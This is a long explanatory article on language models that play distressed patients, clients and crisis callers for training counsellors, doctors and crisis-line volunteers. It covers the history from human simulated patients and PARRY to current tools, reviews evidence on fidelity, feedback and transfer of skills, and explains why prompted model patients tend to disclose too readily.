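# AI role-play of distressed people for training: fidelity and risk

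## What simulated patients are, and how language models came to play them

An AI patient is a language model that plays a patient, client or caller so that a trainee can practise on it. The trainee may be a medical student, counsellor, doctor or crisis-line volunteer. Such practice used to require a person, often an actor, who had learned to portray someone ill or distressed for teaching or assessment. This person is called a simulated patient.

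A crisis-line volunteer who has not yet answered a real contact might practise by chatting with a language model that plays a distressed person from a written character description. The person gives short replies, mentions a bad week, changes the subject, and some minutes later writes that they want to die. The volunteer must choose whether to ask outright about a plan, put the feeling into words, or offer reassurance that may close the subject. No life depends on the choice. Afterwards the software comments on the volunteer's messages, and the volunteer can try the same conversation another way. CARE, the practice website behind *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), works in a similar way. A novice counsellor picks a patient from a library, the patient is ambivalent or vague about the problem, and a separate feedback model labels what was good or weak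 in each of the counsellor's replies.

### The programmed patient

People were playing simulated patients about sixty years before language models did. Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, brought the first simulated patient into a student clerkship in 1963. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea to three experiences. As a chief resident, Barrows had worked under a physician who watched each student's whole examination of a patient because nobody else did. Later, a patient who had been examined in a neurology board exam told Barrows that he had taken revenge on a hostile examinee by faking his findings, moving his Babinski sign (an upward turn of the big toe that points to damage in the brain or spinal cord) from one foot to the other. Then, while making a teaching film with an artist's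 model, Barrows realised that he could coach her to present a neurological illness and have her assess the students too.

The first character, Patty Dugger, had multiple sclerosis, and Barrows modelled her on a real patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital. Rose McWilliams, who played her, learned to simulate paralysed legs, loss of sensation and a blind eye, as well as the real patient's anxiety. Barrows gave McWilliams a checklist for recording what each student did.

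Many colleagues thought using simulated patients was undignified. One comment on the debut was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School", and hosts who invited Barrows to lecture on neurology often asked him not to discuss simulated patients. In 1964 he and Stephen Abrahamson, who directed research in medical education at the university, published the method as "The Programmed Patient". When medical schools around the country complained to the dean, Barrows sent each of them a copy of the article.

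American medical schools adopted the method anyway, according to Piot, Attoe and colleagues (2021) in *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education*. The roles expanded from physical symptoms to include difficult relationships between doctor and patient, and simulated patients began to appear in examinations. They became routine there through the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates pass through a series of short stations. Each station has a single task, such as taking a history, and an examiner watches and fills in a checklist or rating scale. Psychiatry was slower to adopt simulation, although psychotherapy teaching had long used role-play.

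A standardized patient is portrayed the same way for every trainee. Examinations need this consistency because marks would otherwise depend partly on which candidates met an easier patient. Many writers use "simulated" and "standardized" interchangeably, but Chaturvedi and Chandra (2010), in *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training*, point out that a standardized patient can also be someone with a real illness who has learned to present it consistently.

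Any exercise of this kind has five parts: a case, a portrayal, the trainee's response, feedback and assessment. Chaturvedi and Chandra describe a short version at a psychiatric institute in Bangalore. Faculty write the case, for instance a 21-year-old management student who has feared all vehicles since a bus accident four months ago and now sleeps badly. About an hour before the exercise, they give the case to a junior psychiatrist, and a senior colleague coaches the psychiatrist in playing the patient. The interviewer learns fifteen minutes before starting that the task is to assess the sleep problem, and has ten minutes to do it. Observers then give feedback with examples, and the faculty record their assessment on a form. The person playing the patient can also say which questions upset or confused them, which real patients seldom tell the person in charge of their care.

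### From PARRY to ClientBot

Piot and colleagues quote a demanding definition of a simulated patient, which requires a portrayal so accurate "that the simulation cannot be detected by a skilled clinician". A computer program can be tested the same way as an actor, and one was in the early 1970s. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built the program, PARRY, to imitate a paranoid patient in an interview by teletype. An earlier program, ELIZA, had imitated a therapist in the 1960s.

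Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, explain how the program worked. The interviewer typed one sentence at a time. The program searched it for word patterns and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" counted as malevolent because it suggested constraint, while an offer of help was benevolent. The program then adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and mistrust rose with both, while friendly or neutral remarks let all three fall. The program then chose a reply from lists of ready-made sentences, based on the topic and the three levels. When anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, for example, it used a list of hostile counter-attacks.

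Colby and Hilf tested the program by having eight psychiatrists, who did not know a program was involved, each interview it and one real paranoid patient. They then sent the paired transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one patient in each pair was a computer model, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who received the same pairs, which is about what guessing would produce.

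The result is weaker than it sounds because the judges read short transcripts and could not ask questions themselves. Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if judges could question it. Simulating paranoia also made the program's failures harder to notice. When it recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with its topic or switched to another, which looks like guardedness in a suspicious patient. In the published transcript, the interviewer asks how the patient likes the hospital, and the answer is "I don't communicate very much with others." Still, PARRY reacted to how the interviewer treated it, which a training partner needs to do.

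For decades afterwards, programs of this type relied on rules written by hand, and each new case needed new rules. Some trainers used filmed patients instead, but a film can't respond to the trainee's answers. The rule-based approach is still used. *Lilobot* (Grundmann, Al Owayyed and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bullied child for a Dutch children's helpline, using an explicit model of the child's beliefs, desires and intentions.

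ClientBot was the first well-documented attempt to train a program to play a therapy client from examples. In *Development and Evaluation of ClientBot*, Tanana, Soma and colleagues (2019) trained two neural networks on 2,354 psychotherapy transcripts, and trained one of the networks on film dialogue as well. That network gave the first five replies because it was good at small talk, and the other then took over for longer talk about problems. The researchers had to make "I don't know" rarer and block "I love you", which came from the film dialogue. ClientBot had no fixed character. For example, when asked where it was from, it ranked both "I'm from Ohio" and "From the north" among its best answers.

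Their trial of 151 people without counselling training tested the value of immediate feedback, not of the simulated client. Both groups chatted with ClientBot, but only one group received feedback on its use of open questions and reflections (a reflection restates what the client has said). After the feedback stopped, that group still used 76 percent more reflections than the other, though no more open questions.

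Crisis lines wanted simulated callers with specific personas. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026) places Crisisbot next in this line of work. Crisisbot simulated callers to a suicide-prevention hotline, and its replies varied by persona but tended to be shorter than those of real callers. In 2021 The Trevor Project, an American suicide-prevention organisation for LGBTQ young people, introduced "Riley", a simulated teenager from North Carolina who was anxious and depressed. According to The Batch's *Chatbots Against Depression*, the simulator used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis* reports that the developers drew on thousands of transcripts of role-plays between staff and volunteers. The Trevor Project introduced the simulator because nearly 70 percent of its digital counsellors volunteered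 at night or at weekends, when staff could not easily rehearse with them. Young people who contact the service still reach a human being.

### Who uses AI patients now

Crisis Now reports that two Trevor Project employees of that period later founded ReflexAI, which sells simulated conversations to crisis services. One customer is Volunteers of America Western Washington, which answers calls for 988, the US national suicide and crisis line. New 988 counsellors must complete role-plays before they start, and according to ReflexAI's *VOAWW Research Brief* (2025), the centre has added AI simulations to that training. In Oregon, Lines for Life uses two simulated callers, Finley and Dylan, each with a biography. It began using them partly because role-play between colleagues is awkward when both know who is really on the line.

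Universities have since started using AI patients and clients too. OpenAI's *Practice before the stakes are real*, from August 2026, describes SimPatient at the University of St Andrews, where medical students question a virtual patient, propose a diagnosis, get individual feedback and can repeat the case. At St. Edward's University and Palo Alto University, Carlos Castañeda configured a version of ChatGPT to play counselling clients. Undergraduates practise with clients who are homesick or stressed about their studies, and graduate students practise with more ambiguous cases. The phrase "simulation over" ends the role-play and brings up feedback. Castañeda reads the transcript and sets the grade himself, treating the model's score as advice. The University of Toronto's *Can AI help future social workers enhance their counselling skills* reports that social work students there have practised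 on an AI client in three sections of a mental health course, the programme's first use of one.

These accounts come from suppliers and the institutions themselves. They are good evidence that people use the tools, but they don't reliably show whether the practice works.

### How a model takes a role

Castañeda's preparation consists of a written client profile, a presenting concern, boundaries, and the facts the client may disclose. This is enough because a language model works by continuing the text it is given. It calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, which includes the words of many kinds of people in many kinds of trouble. They then train it further to behave as an assistant. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two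 stages of this further training for models intended for mental health work. The model first imitates example dialogues, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that are safe, helpful and in keeping with therapeutic principles.

Designers usually turn the assistant into a patient without retraining it, by writing a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation and that the trainee normally does not see. The client prompt in *PatientAct* (2026) begins by telling the model who it is, with blanks for name, gender, age group, occupation, marital status and cultural background. It then covers the person's reasons for coming to therapy, what triggered the problem, their strengths and supports, and their ways of coping. It instructs the model to play a real human being with "defenses, and ways of talking" rather than a textbook case.

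The prompt adds rules of conduct to the profile. *CounselTraj* (2026), whose client prompt is used for evaluation rather than teaching, has a typical set. The client should disclose information gradually and may be hesitant, brief, resistant or confused. It may add small plausible details but no major new events. It must not offer professional counselling knowledge or analyse itself as a counsellor would.

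At each turn, the software gives the model the rules, the profile and the conversation so far, and the model writes the client's next line. The model has no other record of the character, so if a trainee asks the name of a sister the profile mentions but doesn't name, the model makes one up. The name carries over to later turns only because it is now in the transcript.

The ban on counselling knowledge makes sense for a language model, though it would be an odd instruction to give an actor. The model has been trained as an assistant and rewarded for being clear, forthcoming and useful, but the patient it has to play is often none of these.

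### Stating severity and comparing groups

A case also has to specify how ill the character is. The usual measure for depression is the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire. The person rates how often each symptom, such as low mood or poor sleep, has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). By convention, a total of 0 to 4 means minimal depression, 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 to 27 severe. The ninth item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. It adds at most three points, so a character can score in the mild range and still be thinking about suicide every day.

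Studies that compare groups of trainees often report an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

*AI-assisted virtual patient simulation and communication self-efficacy in healthcare professions students* (Merla, 2026) reports a study at the University of Foggia in Italy in which 28 students trained with a voice-based AI patient and 28 with ordinary role-play. Afterwards, all the students rated their confidence in communicating. The AI group averaged 5.74 points higher, an effect size (d) of 1.18. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the AI group was more confident than about 88 percent of the other group. With so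 few students, the estimate of d is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.76.

The effect size d can be calculated in different ways. In *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient* (Yanagita and Uehara, 2026), 48 Japanese medical students interviewed both a text-based AI patient and a physician playing the patient. Examiners scored the interviews with the physician 1.24 points higher on average. Dividing this by the spread of the students' scores, 1.7 points, gives a d of about 0.73. Because every student did both interviews, one can instead divide by the spread of the differences between each student's two scores, which gives a d of about 0.53. The value of d also doesn't show what the scale measures. The Foggia figure is based on how confident students felt, while the Japanese one is based on how well examiners thought they performed.

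## What practice with human actors teaches, and why

Research on human simulated patients supports fairly well the claim that trainees who practise with actors do better than trainees who don't. It gives little support to the claim that a more realistic patient teaches more, and it is divided on whether trainees apply what they learned when they see real patients. A course can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another.

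### Practice against no practice

*Communication skills interventions for medical students* (2021), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, covers 76 studies of 10,124 students. It compared students who took a communication course with students who had only the usual curriculum or were waiting for a place. Experts scored the trained students' conversations 0.92 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.31), a large effect. The trained students were also better at gathering information (1.07) and showing empathy (0.64), but rapport hardly changed.

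The reviewers found no such gain in overall skill or empathy when simulated patients did the scoring. One likely reason is that an expert looks for the behaviours the course taught, such as open questions, while the person in the conversation judges how it felt. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, and the reviewers rated most of this evidence low quality.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of practice, because the courses ranged from individual role-play with feedback to demonstrations for large groups. Four studies with 1,578 students compared learning by doing with more conventional instruction, and the difference was 0.08, with an interval that included zero. The reviewers had too little confidence in that figure for it to settle how much of the benefit comes from the practice itself.

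Results for working clinicians are more modest. Hilaire (2013), in *The Need for Communication Skills Training in Oncology*, summarises a meta-analysis by Barth and Lannen of 13 controlled studies in cancer care. Every course lasted at least six hours and included role-play. Compared with no training, the effect on communication was 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81). The Cochrane review *Do courses aimed at improving the way healthcare professionals communicate with people* (2018) included only randomized trials and assessed each behaviour separately. Trained staff showed more empathy, but only by 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32), and they were probably no better at drawing out patients' concerns. These two reviews of the same field differ enough that quoting any single figure for what training achieves could be misleading.

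### How much realism matters

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real encounter, in appearance or in function. High-fidelity simulators can cost nearly six figures, and hospitals and universities justify the price by citing large gains over groups that had no training. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) pointed out in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* that this comparison can't show whether a much cheaper simulator would have taught just as much.

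They therefore looked for studies that compared high-fidelity with low-fidelity simulation and measured performance, and found 24. Both types of training consistently beat no training. In nearly all the studies, any advantage for high fidelity was small enough to be due to chance, and the average differences were between 1 and 2 percent.

The studies covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex emergencies such as cardiac resuscitation. None of them was about conversation. *Relative effectiveness of high- versus low-fidelity simulation in learning heart sounds*, for example, compared students who trained on Harvey, a heart-sound simulator, with students who used a CD, and tested whether they could recognise heart sounds in simulations and in actual patients. The CD gave students no chest to examine with a stethoscope, but it did reproduce the sounds they had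 to learn to recognise.

More realism may even hinder training. Chen, Grierson and Norman, in *Evaluating the impact of high- and low-fidelity instruction*, observe that a more authentic simulator is also more complex, which may reduce learning, and that it usually offers fewer variations of each condition. In a later review of randomized trials of training in heart sounds, Osborne and colleagues suggest that high fidelity may not be significantly better. *Simulation instructional design features with differences in clinical outcomes*, another later review, reports that no type of simulator was clearly best.

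Realism still matters in a simulated conversation. The counterpart of the heart sound is the other person's behaviour: what they hold back, what makes them say more, and how they react to a clumsy remark. A simulation that gets this behaviour wrong leaves out what the trainee is meant to learn, whereas one that lacks a face or a consulting room may lose very little.

Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, propose dropping the word "fidelity" from health education. People usually take it to mean that a simulator looks, feels and acts like a human patient, and several studies had found that this had no bearing on how much students learned. Hamstra and colleagues would replace it with two terms, physical resemblance, which is the outward likeness, and functional alignment (they write "functional task alignment"), which is the match between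 what the simulation demands of the trainee and what the real task demands. They advise designers to worry less about resemblance and more about alignment, and to pay attention to whether trainees are engaged and willing to suspend disbelief.

A crisis-line volunteer, for example, has to notice a hint and ask about suicide while the caller avoids the subject. A typed exchange can require this skill even without a voice or face. An actor who weeps convincingly but announces the suicidal thoughts in the first minute removes the need for it. Much of the alignment in a conversation therefore depends on response contingency, the degree to which the simulated person reacts differently to skilled and unskilled behaviour. If the caller opens up whatever the volunteer writes, a careful question and a hasty reassurance get the same response, and the volunteer has no reason to prefer one to the other.

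### Classmates, actors and real patients

Changing who plays the patient is the nearest thing to a test of how much realism matters in conversation practice. A classmate is cheaper than a trained actor, but the two students know each other and are the same age, and the one playing the patient has had only a few minutes with the script. A trained actor removes all these problems, so if realism mattered much, students who practise with actors should do better.

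Xiao and Fu (2025), in *Is the use of standardized patients more effective than role-playing*, pooled ten studies, with 721 students, that compared actors with role-playing. The overall difference was 0.073 in favour of actors, with a confidence interval from −0.104 to 0.250, so it could easily be zero. Of seven outcomes, only self-confidence showed a significant advantage for actors (0.415). The difference in communication was 0.200 in favour of actors, but that estimate combines three results that disagreed widely, and its confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.92.

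Even the finding on confidence is shaky. Xiao and Fu treated self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task, as a separate outcome and found a difference of −0.087, slightly in favour of classmates. Confidence and self-efficacy are nearly the same thing, so it is odd that actors should raise one and not the other. Half of the ten studies were quasi-experiments, without full random assignment. Cochrane's reviewers also compared actors with classmates in student courses, and their estimate for overall communication skill, 0.17, was just as uncertain.

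Gorski, Prokop-Dorner and colleagues (2022), in *The Use of Simulated Patients Is more Effective than Student Role Playing*, did find a clear difference, although in attitudes, not skill. The medical school in Kraków introduced a communication course in which students played patients for each other, and the following year it replaced much of this role-play with actors. Students who had worked with actors averaged 4.0 on a questionnaire about patient-centred attitudes, compared with 2.91 for those who had practised with classmates and 2.74 for an earlier year that had no course.

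The size of that jump is a reason for caution, since a whole course with classmates had apparently achieved almost nothing. The students came from different year groups and were not randomly assigned. In the year with actors, 43 percent declined the survey, compared with 25 percent in the year with classmates, and those who agreed may have been the ones who liked the course. A second questionnaire on patient-centred attitudes showed no difference.

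The six students who joined a focus group explained why actors felt different. They found it hard to discuss problems seriously with a colleague from their own group, and the rest of the group got distracted. They couldn't predict how a stranger would react, and one student met verbal aggression for the first time. These reasons concern engagement and response, and none of them requires the actor to be ill. Role-play between classmates has an advantage that neither an actor nor a language model can offer, because each student takes a turn as the patient and finds out how the questions feel.

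Britz, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of using simulated or real patients on undergraduate medical students*, tried to separate the effect of a real patient from the effect of believing that the patient is real. They studied 146 third-year medical students in Frankfurt who took a three-and-a-half-hour teaching unit on taking a history and obtaining consent for surgery. Of these, 49 practised with a patient they knew was an actor, 44 with an actor whom they and their tutors all believed to be a real patient, and 53 with a real patient.

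Between five and twelve weeks later, 131 of the students sat an OSCE. Three or four of the eight stations tested communication, and students had two minutes to read each task and five to carry it out. The examiners were surgeons who didn't know how each student had trained. Two-thirds of the mark came from a checklist of content, such as whether the student asked about allergies, and one-third from ratings of how the student dealt with the patient. The groups did not differ significantly in content, interaction or total marks.

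Britz and colleagues conclude that training with simulated patients "appears to be equivalent" to training with real ones. The study's design doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The abstract describes the students as randomized, but according to the methods section, the dean's office allocated them to groups, and individual randomization was impossible because the study was part of the curriculum. Differences between the groups or their tutors could have hidden or produced an effect.

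The numbers are a further problem. Britz and colleagues planned the study to detect an effect of f = 0.4. The statistic f describes how far several group averages spread apart:

f = standard deviation of the group means / standard deviation within groups

By convention, an f of 0.1 is small, 0.25 is medium and 0.4 is large. With three groups, an f of 0.4 means that the best and worst groups differ by at least 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers recruited more students than their plan required, so they could have detected a somewhat smaller gap, but they would probably have missed a small one. Failing to find a difference is a weaker result than showing equivalence, which would have required them to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference was smaller.

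The "real" patients were also unusual. Britz and colleagues recruited them from the university's own pool of simulated patients, so that skill at giving feedback would not differ between the groups. They described their own illnesses without a script, but they were used to students and met them in a training room. The study therefore compared true and invented stories told by the same sort of person in the same place, rather than comparing actors with the frightened, tired or impatient people on a ward.

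Finally, the unit guaranteed each student only one practice conversation, either a history or a consent discussion. The students then did a surgical internship and probably spoke to real patients before the examination. No group went without training, so nobody can tell whether the practice conversation improved anyone's marks. However, students who knew they were talking to an actor did not do noticeably worse than those who thought the patient was genuine. This is somewhat reassuring for AI role-play, because trainees always know that an AI patient isn't real.

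### Feedback, repetition and difficulty

If the identity of the patient makes so little difference, the benefit of practice must come largely from how teachers organise it. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for training in which a person works on a specific weakness, slightly beyond their current ability, gets immediate feedback and tries again. Ordinary work offers few of these conditions, because patients rarely explain what went wrong and a doctor can't have the same conversation twice, even over a career of thousands. That may be why, as Cochrane's reviewers note in the cancer review, communication doesn't reliably improve with experience.

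*Comparative effectiveness of instructional design features in simulation-based education* (2013) tests these ingredients one by one. It draws on studies that compared one simulation with another, such as training with feedback and training without it. According to an essay on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, it covered 289 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. The table gives the effects on skills. The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

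| Feature of the training | Studies | Effect on skills | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of difficulty | 20 | 0.68 | below 0.001 |
| Repetitive practice | 7 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Practice spread over time | 6 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Teaching adapted to the individual | 59 | 0.52 | below 0.001 |
| Feedback | 80 | 0.44 | below 0.001 |
| More time | 23 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| Variation in the cases | 16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

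All of these are larger than the differences that Norman and colleagues found for fidelity, although the figures are in different units. The estimate for feedback draws on 80 studies, while the one for repetition draws on seven and narrowly misses the usual threshold. More importantly, this research covers technology-enhanced simulation, in which trainees mostly work with devices such as mannequins. Its findings may not carry over to conversations, because repeating a stitch until it is right differs from repeating a conversation with someone who has just heard that they are dying.

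There is direct evidence that specific feedback improves conversation skills. Cochrane's reviewers compared courses that gave students personal, specific feedback with those that gave general feedback or none. Across six studies with 502 students, specific feedback improved overall communication by 0.58 (0.29 to 0.87). The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result, which was more than they had in most of their findings. The gain in reflections in the ClientBot trial is consistent with this result.

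Trainees also get feedback during the conversation. Britz and colleagues cite interviews in which students described noticing from the simulated patient's responses whether things were going well. When a patient goes quiet after a badly timed question, the trainee can connect the two immediately, whereas a tutor's comment comes afterwards and has to refer back to something said ten minutes earlier. This only works if the patient reacts fairly to what the trainee says, because a patient who warms to empty reassurance teaches the trainee to offer it. Response contingency therefore matters for feedback as well as realism.

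Repetition lets trainees act on the feedback. Students in Frankfurt had little chance to do this because each could count on only one conversation, a common problem when a class has to share an actor's time. What trainees can take in also depends on how the difficulty is graded. A beginner who meets a furious relative in the first session may learn only that such conversations are unbearable, while someone who always meets cooperative patients never practises the hard part.

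*Teaching communication skills in clinical settings* (Carvalho, Pais and colleagues, 2014) describes a nine-month programme in Porto that had time for all this. Doctors, nurses, psychologists and other health workers early in their careers attended classes twice a week, for five hours each. About two-thirds of the teaching was role-play in groups of six or seven, with comments from the group and from two tutors who stayed with it throughout. The first three months covered the structure of an interview and building a relationship. Strong emotions and bad news came next, and only the last three months dealt with children, people who can't speak, and patients with depression or anxiety.

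### From the actor to the ward

Transfer is the use of a practised skill outside the simulation, above all with real patients. Carvalho and colleagues tested it by having the Porto participants record 25-minute interviews. Each participant interviewed an actor before the programme, then both an actor and one of their own patients after three, six and nine months. Tutors scored each recording on a checklist of 25 communication tasks. Twenty-five people took part in the first year and 20 in the second.

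Before the programme, participants completed 37 percent of the tasks with actors in the first year and 31 percent in the second. After the programme, they completed between 62 and 72 percent. With real patients the averages were 72, 70 and 71 percent, not significantly different from the scores with actors. Carvalho and colleagues concluded that the skills had transferred. Barth and Lannen had also found that trained cancer care staff communicated about equally well whether researchers tested them with simulated or real patients.

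The Porto figures don't quite establish it. Nobody recorded an interview with a real patient before the programme, so the study can't show how much those interviews improved, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Real patients sometimes brought up distressing matters that took most of the 25 minutes. The tutors then marked the tasks that the participant hadn't reached as not applicable, which was sensible but raised the percentage. The participants had also volunteered, and they knew that the recordings counted towards their grades. At best, the study shows that they could use the skills with a patient when they knew someone would watch, but not whether they used them in routine practice.

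J. Randall Curtis of the University of Washington and colleagues published a harder test in *JAMA* in 2013. Medical Xpress' *Simulation-based communication training does not improve quality of end-of-life care* (2013) summarises the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 472 trainees, 391 in internal medicine and 81 preparing to be nurse practitioners, to usual education or to eight four-hour sessions on talking about serious illness and death. Each session included practice with simulated patients. Over the following months, seriously ill patients and their families rated the trainees who had looked after them.

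The patients noticed no improvement, rating the trained group 6.5 on average and the others 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.4 (confidence interval −0.1 to 0.9). Families saw no difference either. But the trained group's patients scored 2.2 points higher for depression (confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8) on the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 that leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts and runs from 0 to 24.

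Bays, Engelberg and colleagues (2014), in *Interprofessional communication skills training for serious illness*, analysed trainees' interviews with simulated patients before and after the workshop. The 145 trainees who completed both interviews improved on 8 of 11 behaviours involved in giving bad news and expressing empathy. The trainees therefore communicated better with actors, but either they did not do so with real patients on the ward or the patients' ratings did not reflect the improvement.

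Curtis favours the second possibility. In an interview published as *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, he suggests that patients and families may not be sensitive judges because they don't know what to expect from a clinician. VitalTalk, a training organisation with links to the trial team, responded to the trial in *Our view of the JAMA article* (2013). It adds that many patients received the questionnaire months after meeting the trainee. Some replied that they couldn't remember the trainee well enough or had never had a significant conversation with them. VitalTalk also doubts whether anyone can be "highly satisfied" with what may be the worst conversation of their life, however well the doctor conducts it.

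In the Porto study, the actors also rated the participants, and their ratings unintentionally provide some evidence for this view. In the first year they gave untrained participants 74 percent, and the increase after training was not significant. In the second year the same actors gave the new untrained group 44 percent, much closer to the tutors' scores, and then recorded a large improvement. Carvalho and colleagues think the actors had learned over the year what good communication looks like, an opportunity patients on a ward don't have, although the second group may simply have started out weaker.

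Alex Smith, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who discussed the trial on the palliative care blog GeriPal, isn't convinced that the patients were the problem. He thinks it more likely that a single intensive course is too little, because communication needs continuing practice and feedback. In an editorial quoted by Medical Xpress, Jeffrey Chi and Abraham Verghese of Stanford also allow that the improvement may have been too small for patients to notice, or that trainees didn't recall the training when they needed it. VitalTalk concedes that the course didn't account for what each trainee could already do, although their self-assessments ranged from accurate to wildly wrong. It was also held when the timetable allowed, not when trainees were about to have such conversations. These are serious omissions by the standards of deliberate practice.

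Smith also objects that simulated practice leaves out the conditions on the ward. A first-year resident has a very sick patient, has been on call all night, must leave by 11:30 and carries a pager that goes off every three minutes. In simulated practice, the trainee has a quiet 15 minutes with a patient who expects to talk. In Hamstra and colleagues' terms, the actors may have been entirely lifelike while the exercise was poorly aligned with the job. Trainees practised finding the right words, but much of the difficulty on the ward is finding the time and deciding to start the conversation.

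The rise in depression is harder to interpret. Curtis points out that it was smaller than the minimum change clinicians consider important on this scale, and that talking about death may simply make people sad. A terminally ill reader of VitalTalk's post argued that sadness can be a good sign, since a patient who feels safe enough to be upset has not gone numb. But the increase was greatest among patients of first-year residents. VitalTalk wonders whether the course taught trainees to open the conversation without teaching them to handle what followed. Smith writes that it gave them "confidence and zeal to dive in, but not enough skill". If he is right, confidence is a poor measure of whether training has worked. Confidence is also the only outcome on which Xiao and Fu found actors better than classmates.

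Other results complicate this account. Patients who described their health as poor rated the trained group higher than the untrained group, which suggests that the training may have helped those who most needed such a conversation. That result comes from one subgroup in a trial that found no overall effect, so it still needs to be confirmed. *Oncology Communication Skills Training* describes a Japanese trial by Fujimori and colleagues in which the patients of trained doctors were significantly less depressed than those of untrained ones. Those doctors were oncologists, who routinely give bad news, and the researchers surveyed their patients within a week or two. Both differences fit the explanations that Smith and VitalTalk give for the American result, though no one has tested those explanations side by side. Cochrane's review of cancer care found no good evidence that training staff improves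 patients' health or satisfaction.

Smith's remedy was to continue the training on the ward. Doctors learn spinal taps by doing several under supervision until a senior colleague trusts them to do one alone, and his hospital planned to teach family meetings the same way, with feedback after each one. Such feedback is difficult to arrange. *Training to Promote Empathic Communication in Graduate Medical Education* reports a randomized study of 149 residents at an American hospital, which tested training that combined a workshop with bedside feedback. The training increased the number of skills observers counted by 33 percent in encounters with simulated patients. Of the 74 residents assigned to the training, 71 completed the workshop, but only 30 of those completed the feedback with real patients.

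## How a language model is made to play a distressed person

The simplest way to build an AI patient is to put a full description of the character in the system prompt. A patient made this way usually sounds troubled but is over-cooperative. It discloses too early, accepts suggestions too readily and recovers too fast. Practice is useful because the patient's response depends on what the trainee does, but an over-cooperative patient opens up to skilled and clumsy trainees alike.

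*PatientAct*, for example, ran the same case through four simulators, each talking to the same AI therapist. The client is an elderly woman, depressed after criticism at work and continuing conflict with her partner. In one simulator, whose prompt contained her whole profile, she explained by the fourth turn that she was always walking on eggshells and second-guessing herself for fear of upsetting him. By the seventh she had thought of a remedy, speaking up about something small, and later she felt a little lighter. The therapist had done very little to cause this, since its instructions forbade it to teach techniques or suggest plans.

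### Why a full profile makes an easy patient

One reason the model reveals too much is that everything in the prompt is equally available to it, from the character's bad sleep to a childhood humiliation. An actor also knows the whole case but has learned over a lifetime what people tell strangers, while the model has at best an instruction not to reveal everything.

The PatientAct team tested this cause by putting the full profile in their system's prompt, which normally leaves most of it out. Annotators' average rating for the quality of the client's resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78 out of 5, a larger drop than when the team removed any other component.

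The other cause is the model's training as a helpful assistant, which a short description of a difficult person doesn't undo. Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Roleplay-doh*, asked experienced counsellors to describe a patient for GPT-4 to play. Some described the patient as "reluctant" or "not talkative", but GPT-4 still played a forthcoming one. The counsellors also found these patients too articulate. One counsellor said that real patients rarely announce that they feel hopeless, because the feeling shows in how they talk.

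Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, add that models have had little chance to learn resistance, a client's avoidance of disclosure or change. Resistance is common in counselling but rare in public collections of counselling conversations. The people who prepare these collections tend to leave out difficult exchanges for ethical and privacy reasons.

The two causes need different remedies. Hiding part of the profile does not make the model less agreeable, and a model that has learned to be difficult may still reveal a secret that is in its prompt.

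### Profiles with a theory behind them

Early AI patients were built from a few lines of description, and the model generated the rest. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) replaced the description with a diagram that therapists already use in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats distress by working on the thoughts and beliefs that maintain it. The diagram has eight parts: relevant history, core beliefs, intermediate beliefs, coping strategies, a situation, and the automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviour that the situation triggers.

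For example, a prompt might describe an invented man who believes deep down that he is helpless and has concluded that asking for help will expose him. When his manager asks to speak to him, he immediately thinks he is about to lose his job, feels anxious, and calls in sick the next day. A model given these details can give consistent answers to questions about the sick day, the manager and the fear.

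Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 such diagrams, taking ideas from summaries of therapy transcripts. They also wrote instructions for six ways of talking: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential and eager to please. The software puts one diagram and one style into GPT-4's prompt. After the conversation, the trainee tries to reconstruct the diagram and compares the attempt with the original.

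Patient-Ψ simulated the woman on eggshells. Each of its patients keeps one style of talking for the whole session, so a reserved patient stays reserved whether the trainee is kind or dismissive. PatientAct also criticizes the diagram for recording what a person believes without explaining how the belief arose or what keeps it going.

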